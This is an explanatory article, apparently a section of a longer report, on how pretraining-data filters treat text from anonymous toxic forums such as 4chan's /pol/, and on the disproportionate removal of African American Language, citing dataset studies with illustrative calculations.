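# Filtering Toxic Anonymous Forums out of Pretraining Data: What It Does to a Model's Values and Character

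## What are anonymous toxic forums, and how does their text reach a language model?

Anonymous toxic forums are discussion sites where people post without a lasting identity and where insults, slurs and extremist politics are normal. The best known is 4chan, which Christopher Poole launched in 2003. *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (2020) recounts that 8chan, a similar site launched later, lost its service provider in August 2019 and came back as 8kun. Journalists and researchers often group these sites with Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, although members of those two post under account names.

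Language models learn from text that developers copy from the web, which includes these forums. Developers filter the text first, and many of their filters aim to remove abuse. Whether this filtering changes the finished model's manners, honesty or opinions depends partly on how much forum text there was to remove and on when in training developers would have used it.

### From a web page to a trained model

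A language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given in the same manner, whether that text is a recipe or a forum quarrel. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

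Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. The smaller versions of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, were pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The post-training recipe for OLMo 2's successor, reused in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), has 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. Some developers add a stage between the two, such as the "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected text described in *Olmo 3* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining text greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do.

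Most open pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. According to the Mozilla Foundation, more and more sites want to block Common Crawl's crawler. A site can therefore be missing from a dataset before any filtering.

The next steps often follow the order used for OLMo 2's web text, which came from a dataset called DCLM. DCLM began as a raw pool of crawled pages. A heuristic filter (fixed rules, such as a minimum number of sentences or a banned-word list) removed some of them, and another step removed duplicates. A quality classifier, a trained model that scores how closely a text resembles a chosen set of good examples, then selected the top 10% of what remained.

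C4 is an English dataset filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot using only rules. One rule drops any page containing a word from a list of over 400, as Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* explains. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtering reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion, or about one token in nine.

### How an imageboard works

4chan is an imageboard. A user starts a thread by posting an image and a message to one of the site's boards (there were 70 in January 2020), and others reply. Posting doesn't require an account, and nearly everyone keeps the default name, "Anonymous". A poster who wants to be recognized can type a password, which the site turns into a short code that stays the same from thread to thread. These codes appear on fewer than 1% of the posts that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected from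 the "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, for *Raiders of the Lost Kek*.

There are no likes or upvotes either, so a reply is the only response a post can get. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) found that 57% of posts on /pol/ get no direct reply. Hine and colleagues suspect that relying on replies rewards provocation, since the surest way to be noticed is to make somebody angry enough to answer. Moderation is light. Volunteers called janitors can delete posts and recommend bans, but /pol/ serves partly as a containment board for material that would disturb the rest of the site.

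Threads also expire, because each board holds a limited number and every new thread pushes out the one that has gone longest without a post. A reply moves a thread back to the top, though on /pol/ this stops working after 300 replies. The site keeps an expired thread for seven days and then deletes it. On /b/, the "random" board, an earlier study cited by Hine and colleagues found a median thread life of 3.9 minutes. A crawler that visits only occasionally will miss nearly all of this text. Old threads survive because outside archives such as 4plebs keep copies at their own web addresses.

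Reddit also hosts plenty of abuse, but it gives data curators much more information for judging posts. Users have persistent account names and vote posts up or down, and each community has moderators whose removals leave a visible mark where the text was. OpenAI used the votes to build GPT-2's training set in 2019, collecting web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Reddit text is also used in training. The midtraining mix in *Olmo 3* includes 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model wrote from Reddit material. 4chan posts have no comparable reader ratings, so a curator has only the text to judge by.

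### The corpus behind most experiments

Most experiments with 4chan text draw on the dataset in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. Starting in June 2016, a program fetched the list of live /pol/ threads every five minutes and saved a full copy of any thread that had just dropped off the list. By 1 November 2019 it had collected the text and metadata, but not the images, of 134.5 million posts in over 3.3 million threads. Roughly half the posts came from the United States, based on the country flags the site attaches. About 6% of threads are missing, apparently because janitors (the site's volunteer moderators) had removed them.

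Papasavva and colleagues then used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to give every post that contained text scores between 0 and 1. About 37% of posts scored above 0.5 for general toxicity, and 27% did for "severe" toxicity, a measure that is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

So most posts on /pol/, one of the most notorious boards on the web, score below the usual toxicity threshold. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) uses 4chan as its "(almost) completely toxic" data, but by these scores that description is too strong, because much of the corpus is people talking coarsely about elections, money and work. The scores may also be too low. In September 2016, after Google had announced machine-learning tools against trolling, /pol/ users agreed to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. Hine and colleagues found that use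 of the word "google" on the board rose to more than five times its normal rate within a day. The surge had faded by September 26, but the substitutes remained in use as slang. A classifier that looks at one short text at a time will often miss the slur in such a sentence. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that uses the corpus as test text, ranks the corpus's toxicity with the worst of a collection from misogynist forums, and its hate speech above that of Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

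4chan's boards differ in subject and in how often hate words appear. Hine and colleagues searched posts from the summer of 2016 for terms from a crowdsourced dictionary of hate words and found at least one in 12% of posts on /pol/, 7.3% on the international board and 6.3% on the sports board, compared with 2.2% of a sample of tweets from that autumn. Other boards cover technology and Japanese comics. In machine-learning papers, "4chan data" nearly always means posts from /pol/, a political board, between 2016 and 2019, during Donald Trump's first campaign and presidency. A result obtained with that data may not hold for the technology board, let alone for anonymous forums in general.

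### How much forum text the datasets contain

In April 2023 *The Washington Post* published a ranking of the websites in C4 by number of tokens. Researchers at the Allen Institute, who had rebuilt the dataset, supplied all 15.7 million domains, and the journalists merged mobile and language versions of the same site, as they describe in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. Stormfront ranked 27,505th. Kiwi Farms supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, or about 60,000, the length of a short novel. 4chan ranked 484,297th, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*.

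It's hard to judge from a site's rank how much text it supplied, but one known token count gives an upper limit for 4chan. The programmer Simon Willison found that his own site ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens (Willison, 2023). 4chan ranked lower, so its own pages make up under one token in 800,000 of C4.

Expiring threads probably explain part of this, and the word list probably explains another part. A forum page holds a whole thread, and if one post in eight contains a slur, a page of forty posts almost certainly contains at least one. However, the count is by domain, so it doesn't attribute a thread to 4chan if the text comes from an archive site or a blogger who quotes it at length.

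Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist speech by examining the text of documents instead of their web addresses. They drew 200,000 random documents from Dolma, the three-trillion-token open corpus used to train the first OLMo models. Four language models flagged extremist speech under three definitions, and GPT-4o mini rechecked what they flagged. Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, then read 30 of the texts that passed the recheck. Ten contained extremist narratives and six more were hate speech. The rest included news reports about terrorism and local political quarrels that she could not classify without context.

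From this they estimate that the sample contains about 100 extremist or hateful documents, or one in 2,000. They treat this rate as a lower bound because they had no practical way to check for documents the models had missed, though thirty close readings are weak evidence for it. Dolma has around five billion documents apart from code, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, the dataset contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful ones.

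Nikolaev and Mattheis's check of sources is more relevant to forums. Kiwi Farms had five documents in the sample. The openly extremist sites mostly had one each, and more of the material came from comments on message boards and general information sites. Two documents came from an archive of leaked extremist group chats kept by journalists, so extremist text can enter a dataset through sites that are not themselves extremist. The researchers did not count 4chan. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can do a comparable count for those models, because the companies do not publish their training text.

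By both counts, 4chan's own pages make up a tiny share of a filtered corpus, while abusive and extremist writing in general, scattered over thousands of ordinary sites, makes up a small but not negligible share.

### What researchers measure in the finished model

Researchers have mostly measured toxicity with Perspective, a classifier from Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. They typically have a model write many continuations, score them with Perspective, and report how many score above 0.5. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of this method. The score measures the classifier's confidence on an artificial mix of text that is half toxic, so a 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object or that the text is twice as bad as a 0.4. Jigsaw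 also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, so toxicity figures from different years are not comparable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody can rerun the old scores.

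The other traits have no single standard test. Strictly, a model is honest if it states what it internally treats as true, but most tests check only whether it answers correctly on questions where people commonly repeat a falsehood. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being accurate. A tester can measure it by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the answer changes. To measure values, researchers give the model political and moral questionnaires and compare its answers with those of human groups. A persona is the character a model plays when it answers, including its typical tone, traits and values. Researchers study it by giving the model personality questionnaires, having people or machines rate its replies, or looking for a matching pattern in its internal activations.

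### Three kinds of evidence

Because a filter acts before pretraining, the direct test is to build two corpora that differ only in the forum text, pretrain the same model from scratch on each, give both the same post-training, and compare them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* comes closest to this test. It describes a series of models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), pretrained on C4 with increasing shares of 4chan text. The highest share was 25%, which the paper calls exaggerated and says was chosen to make sure of catching any turning point. That is more than 200,000 times the share that 4chan's own pages have in C4. An effect at that share shows what the text can do, but leaves open whether a real filter, which would remove only a trace amount of text, would change anything noticeable.

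Such runs are expensive, so many researchers take a finished model and train it further. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) gives cost as its reason for doing this. Its experiments continue the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model for 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. Hobbyists have done the same with /pol/, most famously in the chatbot GPT-4chan. These experiments show how forum text affects a model that has already learned the language and a great deal about the world. They are weak evidence about the effect of filtering, because the forum text comes last and in concentrated form, and the text a model is trained on last tends to affect its output most. In ordinary pretraining, the same posts would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and post-training would come afterward.

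The remaining evidence is by analogy. *Alignment Pretraining* carefully studies how pretraining text affects a model's later behavior, but it varies writing about AI systems, not forum posts. If stories about misbehaving AIs can change a model's behavior even after post-training, abusive threads might too. But the analogy may not hold, because a story about an AI describes something like the model itself, while a quarrel on /pol/ shows how some people talk.

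## How do the filters decide what to drop?

Most filters that catch forum text were designed to remove other things, such as pornography, spam, menus and pages in foreign languages. A curator runs every crawled page through the same series of checks, starting with those that need the least compute. The first checks look at the page's web address, the next apply fixed rules to its text, and the last use trained classifiers. A thread can fail at any stage, and several of the checks drop a friendly thread as easily as an abusive one.

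### Site blocklists

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes in detail how it filters pages by web address. RefinedWeb is a web corpus made for the Falcon language models, and DCLM later reused its fixed rules. RefinedWeb's builders started from a public list of about 4.6 million addresses, intended for universities that want to block sites. More than 4.5 million of the entries are adult sites. The hate and racism category has 390 entries, fewer than one in 10,000, and the chat site category has 244.

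The builders tried the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 0.73% of them. They then removed harmless sites that were among those with the most matches, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. They also searched each address for suspicious words. Some strings ban an address wherever they appear, others only as whole words, and milder ones such as "webcam" only if the address contains at least two of them. The examples they give all concern sex, so this step does little against a hate forum with an innocuous name.

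If a forum's domain is on such a list, the filter drops every thread, even those about cooking. Copies on other domains remain in the data, so a list that names only 4chan misses archives of its threads hosted elsewhere. RefinedWeb also blocks all of Reddit, but to avoid duplicates rather than abuse, since other corpora supply Reddit text and people may combine them with RefinedWeb.

For *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) took Reddit posts from an archive and dropped everything from 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of sexual or other "not safe for work" material. They also dropped comments with fewer than three net votes, comments shorter than 500 characters, and anything that moderators had removed. They chose the vote rule partly because earlier research had linked low scores to emotionally charged exchanges. A curator filtering 4chan has no votes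 or removal marks to use.

### Fixed rules

Most of the text in a web crawl isn't prose. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes C4's rules, which are meant to remove menus, error messages, placeholder text, program code and offensive language. C4 keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It drops any line that mentions Javascript. It drops a whole page if the page has fewer than five sentences, or contains a curly bracket (a sign of code), the phrase "lorem ipsum" or any word from the banned list. It also drops a page if a language detector gives it a probability below 0.99 of being English. When the same three consecutive sentences occur more than once in the corpus, C4 keeps one copy, which reduces repetition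 of the jokes and rants that forum users paste from thread to thread.

Take an invented thread from a cooking board. The crawler has captured eight lines.

| Line on the page | What C4's line rules do |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Delete it: one word, no end punctuation |
| My bread never rises. What am I doing wrong? | Keep it (two sentences) |
| is your yeast old | Delete it: no end punctuation |
| Probably. | Delete it: one word |
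| Stir some into warm water with sugar and wait ten minutes. | Keep it (one sentence) |
| it foamed, thanks anon | Delete it: no end punctuation |
| Also check that your kitchen is not too cold. | Keep it (one sentence) |
| Turn on Javascript to post a reply. | Delete it: mentions Javascript |

The three remaining lines contain four sentences. If C4 counts sentences after applying the line rules, the page is one sentence short and C4 drops it, although nobody in the thread was rude. With one more complete sentence, C4 would keep the page but still remove the unpunctuated replies, including the one saying the advice worked. The forum text C4 keeps therefore leans toward people who punctuate their posts.

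The banned-word rule affects long threads most, because a banned word in any post removes the whole page. Suppose, for illustration, that each post independently has a 5% chance of containing a banned word. A page with n posts is then kept with probability 0.95^n, which is 95% for one post, about 60% for 10, 13% for 40, and 0.6% for 100.

Real posts aren't independent. Abuse tends to cluster in particular threads, so more pages pass the filter. If half of all threads contain no banned words and each post in the other half has a 10% chance of containing one, the average is still 5% per post, but just over half of the 40-post pages now survive. These numbers are illustrative too, but even if the real ones differ, a rule that drops a whole page for one banned word removes long conversations much more often than short articles.

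C4's totals fit this. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives the dataset's size with and without the word list, and the difference is 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The removed documents therefore average about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. Many of the long pages will be fiction, court records or other text that isn't from forums, but the same effect applies to threads.

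A curator can avoid losing a whole thread to one bad comment by splitting threads up. Soldaini and colleagues tested three ways of arranging Reddit text: every comment as its own document, partial threads, and full threads. Small models trained on separate comments did best on their benchmarks, so Dolma uses separate comments, and a filter can drop a bad one without dropping the rest of the thread. The drawback is that the model never trains on a comment together with its replies.

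*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind filtered the training data for its model Gopher. The developers used Google's SafeSearch to remove sexually explicit pages, then applied rules about the form of the text. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of its words must contain a letter. It must also contain at least two of eight very common "stop words": *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. The developers didn't use a list of banned words because earlier work had found that such lists remove a lot of harmless text associated with minority groups.

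The bread thread passes the stop-word rule, as nearly any English conversation would, but it fails the length rule because it has only 46 words. The stop-word rule is meant to catch lists of search keywords and other text that only looks like English. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, still requires two stop words and builds a new list for each language from word frequencies.

Gopher's repetition rules are a greater risk for a forum. They drop a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, if duplicated lines hold more than 20% of its characters, or if repeated phrases of various lengths take up too much of it. For repeated five-word phrases, the limit is 15% of the characters. Forum pages repeat a lot of text because the software prints the same labels above every post and users quote one another. If a page has 40 posts, each with the line "Anonymous" above two lines of text,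 39 of its 120 lines are repeats. That is 32.5%, so the filter drops the page. With three lines of text per post, the share falls to 24% and the page passes this test. Both pages would pass if a program removed the name labels before the filter ran, so whether a thread is kept can depend on how the curator extracted text from the web page.

Other datasets have added rules that affect quick, informal replies. RefinedWeb flags lines that consist of one word or mostly of capital letters, and drops the page if the flagged lines contain more than 5% of its words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a 15-trillion-token web corpus, tested a rule that drops a page if more than 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. The rule removed 3.4% of the tokens in the test, but it would remove a much larger share of a board where most replies are about five words long.

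### Toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers and C4's word list are the only filters that target abuse directly. The best-known classifier is Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records and covered 18 languages, but did not document who labelled the comments or how. They found 29 papers that used it to filter training text. They also report that Google and DeepMind have used it to filter pretraining data, and that Cohere has used a related method.

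Each curator chooses a cutoff for Perspective's scores. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that the documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, and tests five cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.95. Two developers who both filter with Perspective can therefore end up with quite different corpora.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 90 words, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a curator submits a whole forum page, the score reflects the opening post and perhaps a couple of replies. If each post again has an illustrative 5% chance of containing a banned word, and three posts fit into the scored part, then 86% of pages have no banned word in that part, while only 13% of 40-post pages have none anywhere. An abusive thread with a civil opening would therefore pass.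 Curators can prevent this by splitting pages into short passages first, but readers can't tell whether they did from a statement that they "used Perspective".

Many other classifiers are in effect copies of Perspective, because their developers trained them on large sets of labelled comments that Jigsaw published for public competitions. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), for example, describes a filter trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples with the aim of reproducing Perspective's performance. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) traces several popular open classifiers to Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and Civil Comments, a comment platform for news sites. Filters for the whole web have therefore been trained to recognise abuse mainly from comments by Wikipedia editors and readers of news sites.

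A filter trained this way can misread imageboard slang, flagging harmless posts and missing hateful ones. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation. Friendly swearing between regulars therefore counts against a thread. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses hate speech whose meaning depends on background knowledge. The company names that /pol/ users adopted as slurs are an example. Perspective also rates some dialects, including African American Language, as more toxic than others.

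Dolma shows how much depends on the cutoff. Soldaini and colleagues trained two lightweight classifiers on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsafe material, and ran them on each sentence of the web text. Scores clustered near 0 and 1. A cutoff of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, while a cutoff of 0.0004, which catches anything even slightly suspect, removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Small test models generally did better on benchmarks with the stricter cutoff. The builders still chose 0.4, which left more mildly abusive text in Dolma, because the stricter cutoff would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens.

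Unlike C4's page-level rule, sentence-level removal keeps a thread in the corpus and deletes only the sentences that the classifier flags. A user's insult may disappear while the angry reply remains, if the classifier flags nothing in the reply. Whether a model learns anything odd from these one-sided quarrels is an open question, and benchmarks of general ability would be unlikely to show it.

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so curators who rely on it need a replacement. Jigsaw handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that developers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines.

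None of the available substitutes is neutral. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy. A curator could write a policy suited to forums, but the results would depend on its wording, and few people carefully record the wording they use.

### Quality classifiers

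A quality classifier learns to tell good examples from ordinary web pages, so its scores depend on which texts its builders chose as good examples. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the good examples used for OpenAI's GPT-3 as a mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A forum thread resembles none of these, so it will tend to score badly whatever its users are arguing about.

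Classifiers of this type give low scores to most of Common Crawl, according to *AboutMe* (2024), which ran several quality filters over a large sample of web pages. The cutoff then determines how much of the ordinary web gets in along with the polished pages.

Li and colleagues took half of DCLM's good examples from answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by language models.

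The 2026 paper *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* reports that each Reddit example pairs a question with its highest-voted answers. The ordinary examples are a random sample of pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. In total, the classifier trained on about 400,000 documents.

Li and colleagues compared this choice with the older ones by training a seven-billion-parameter model on each corpus. On their main set of 22 benchmark tasks, the model scored 41.0 with the Reddit and instruction examples, 37.5 with the GPT-3 mix and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. None of these tasks measures manners or values, so "quality" here means how much a page helps a model answer test questions.

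The classifier is a fastText model, a crude tool that scores a page by its words and word pairs rather than by its argument. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raise the score most include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "ELI5" (the community's nickname) and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they amend a post. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples and found that it scored some well-written, informative texts near zero. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and anything else that isn't in question-and-answer form, as low quality.

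This could raise or lower an imageboard thread's score. A thread that opens with "Why does my bread never rise?" partly resembles the favoured form, and a rude but informative thread might outscore a sober news report. But 4chan posts lack Reddit's habits of phrasing, and abusive vocabulary probably lowers the score a little, because highly voted explanations and machine-written answers seldom contain slurs.

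The other common approach selects pages for their educational value. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb made this way, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb's 15 trillion. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines both approaches by reusing DCLM's classifier and adding a second one, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. Forum chatter is unlikely to pass this kind of filter, and so are most diaries, reviews and jokes.

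### How much text is left

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured what these steps leave of Common Crawl by applying the filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens. The measurement was part of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, their study of whether large models need filtering at all.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English detector alone | 28.2% |
| Gopher's repetition rules alone | 45.3% |
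| Gopher's stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb steps, including the three above | 13% |
| Full DCLM filtering, including removal of duplicates | 2.1% |

The filters drop much of the same text. A page in Russian, for instance, fails both the English detector and the English stop-word rule. If the first three filters acted independently, they would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4% of the text. The RefinedWeb steps include all three and several more, yet leave twice as much.

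Out of every 1,000 tokens, the filters remove 870 because of language, layout or repetition, and another 109 because they are duplicates or don't look enough like the good examples. A forum thread missing from a DCLM-style corpus was most likely removed by one of these steps, none of which measures how abusive a text is.

### Why a quality filter is not a toxicity filter

Dolma's builders were surprised to find that their quality rules, toxicity classifiers and duplicate removal overlapped very little in the text they removed. A developer therefore can't count on a quality filter to remove abuse as well. The stricter toxicity cutoff would have removed so many tokens because it caught text that the other filters had left alone.

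A carefully edited racist essay has complete sentences, plenty of stop words and little repetition. If it avoids the words on C4's list, it passes every fixed rule described above, unlike the bread thread. A classifier trained on books and encyclopedia articles may well score it highly too. DCLM's classifier learned to separate explanations from random web pages, with no examples labelled as abusive, so any effect it has on abuse is incidental.

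If a model trained on a quality-filtered corpus is more polite than one trained on raw crawl data, the difference could come from removing abuse, or equally from removing chat, advertising and text fragments in general.

### What developers disclose

The builders of open datasets publish their rules and cutoffs, and they disagree about whether to remove hateful text. DeepMind left it in Gopher's training data in 2021 because some applications, such as detecting toxic comments, need a model that can recognise them, and because filtering can introduce new biases against marginalised groups. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored 0.8% of sampled passages above 0.5, so the corpus was mostly mild even without a toxicity filter. RefinedWeb's builders chose not to filter adult content with a classifier, partly for fear of removing text from minorities, and filtered by web address instead. Dolma's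 builders shared that concern but still removed toxic sentences.

In the 2025 dataset papers, GneissWeb uses DCLM's classifier unchanged, and OLMo 2 takes its web text from DCLM. The DCLM team's 2024 choice of good examples, including text that Reddit users had voted for, therefore helps determine which forum text reaches models built by other teams.

Commercial developers have generally said much less. In 2024 Soldaini and colleagues wrote that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, sometimes not even its size. Li and colleagues made a similar complaint about Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Anyone can download these models' weights, but their documentation describes the training text only in broad terms.

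A company's statement that it filters harmful content is not enough to determine what happens to a particular forum thread. The company might drop the whole page for one word, delete a few sentences from it, or score its first 501 characters and keep the rest. In Dolma, changing only the cutoff raised the amount removed from about 6% to about a third. To work out what a model trained on, an outsider would need to know the cutoff, the labelled examples used to train the classifier, and whether it scored pages, posts or sentences.

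## Whose dialects and viewpoints disappear?

Filters that drop pages for containing certain words, or for not resembling an encyclopedia, remove more of some people's writing than of others'. Losing a dialect is different from losing a viewpoint, because people who share a dialect disagree about most things and people can express a viewpoint in any dialect. Researchers have measured the loss of dialects several times but the loss of viewpoints much less, and apparently no one has directly measured the loss of views typical of boards like /pol/.

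### What C4's word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* provides the main figures on dialect. It compares two versions of C4, one built with the banned-word list and one without, so any difference comes from the list alone. The researchers sorted the documents with a dialect detector, a statistical model that others had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The detector uses US census data on race and ethnicity to link wording to groups of speakers. It gives each document a probability for each of four varieties of English, and the researchers assigned the document to the most likely one.

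One of the four is African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety that many African Americans use. Some studies, including this one, call it African American English.

| Variety | Share of documents the list removed | Share of the documents left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

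C4's blocklist removed documents in African American Language (AAL) almost seven times as often as documents in White-aligned English. But AAL makes up only about 0.1% of the version of C4 made without the blocklist, so the blocklist isn't the main reason C4 contains so little AAL.

One listed word removes a whole page, so when pages are long, a small difference in vocabulary can cause a large difference in the share of pages removed. Suppose that 3% of posts in one community and 5% in another contain a listed word, and that posts are independent. If each page has 40 posts, the list keeps about 30% of the first community's pages and 13% of the second's.

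The researchers also found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more strongly associated with removal than any racial or ethnic term. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was the kind of text the list is meant to catch, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

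The same was true of the removed text in general. The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and some others were hate speech. The rest included medicine, religion, law, gaming and infant care. These errors occurred partly because the list was made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A false alarm there removes only one suggestion, while in C4 it removes a whole page.

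### How far to trust the dialect detector

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same detector on 12 open corpora. To check its labels, they had three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts that it had labelled as AAL. The annotators agreed well with one another on whether a text had AAL features but often disagreed with the detector.

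| Detector's probability that a text is AAL | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 23.0% |

The detector of African American Language (AAL) was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the texts it wrongly labeled as AAL were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which contain words common in AAL tweets but no AAL sentences. Some were in other language varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

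The 2021 estimate that AAL makes up 0.07% of C4 is probably too high, since more than half of the texts labelled AAL that annotators read had no AAL features. The size of the error is unclear because most labelled documents scored below 0.5, meaning AAL was only the most likely of the four options, and annotators read none of those. The detector may also miss AAL in documents that don't resemble tweets.

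The 42% removal rate describes a mixture of real AAL and other text, so the rate for real AAL could be higher or lower. The annotators' readings suggest it is higher, because they found AAL more often among the texts the list removed than among those it kept. For example, if the list removes 42 of 100 labelled documents, and half of those 42 and 35% of the other 58 are really AAL, it has removed 21 of about 41 real AAL documents, or roughly half. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the check gives no reason to doubt that the list removes AAL disproportionately. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 AAL-labelled documents without the list and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%, which is close to the earlier result.

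They also used a separate tool to search the labelled documents for 17 grammatical features of AAL. Applying the list made all 17 rarer. The most common feature before filtering, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "he running", became much rarer. Since AAL varies by region and class, the list may remove more of some speakers' writing than of others'.

### Other corpora and other filters

African American Language (AAL) is rare in all 12 corpora, but its share of documents varies about two hundredfold. It is highest in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of web pages, at 0.18%. Dolma and RefinedWeb have 0.12%, FineWeb 0.03% and DCLM's corpus 0.01%. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with high educational scores, has 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. More strictly filtered corpora generally contain less AAL, but the corpora also draw on different sources, so the gaps don't measure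 the effect of filtering alone.

Much of the AAL that remains in C4 is a poor sample of how people speak. About 12% of the AAL-labelled documents share at least one run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and others came from company accounts and forum users who were exaggerating the dialect.

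Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia articles as examples of good text.

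The result is weaker than it looks. In C4, fewer than a third of the documents with such high AAL scores had any AAL features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test mostly compared mainstream prose with lists of artists and search terms, and a quality filter should score such lists low. The test also compared average scores rather than the share of documents each filter would remove at a developer's cutoff.

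A second test used text more likely to be real AAL, including transcribed conversations, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the conversations the best scores, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test included no mainstream text from these genres for comparison, so it shows that genre affects scores but can't show whether filters penalize dialect. Few such transcripts are online, so their good scores add little AAL to a web corpus.

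### Where the bias comes from

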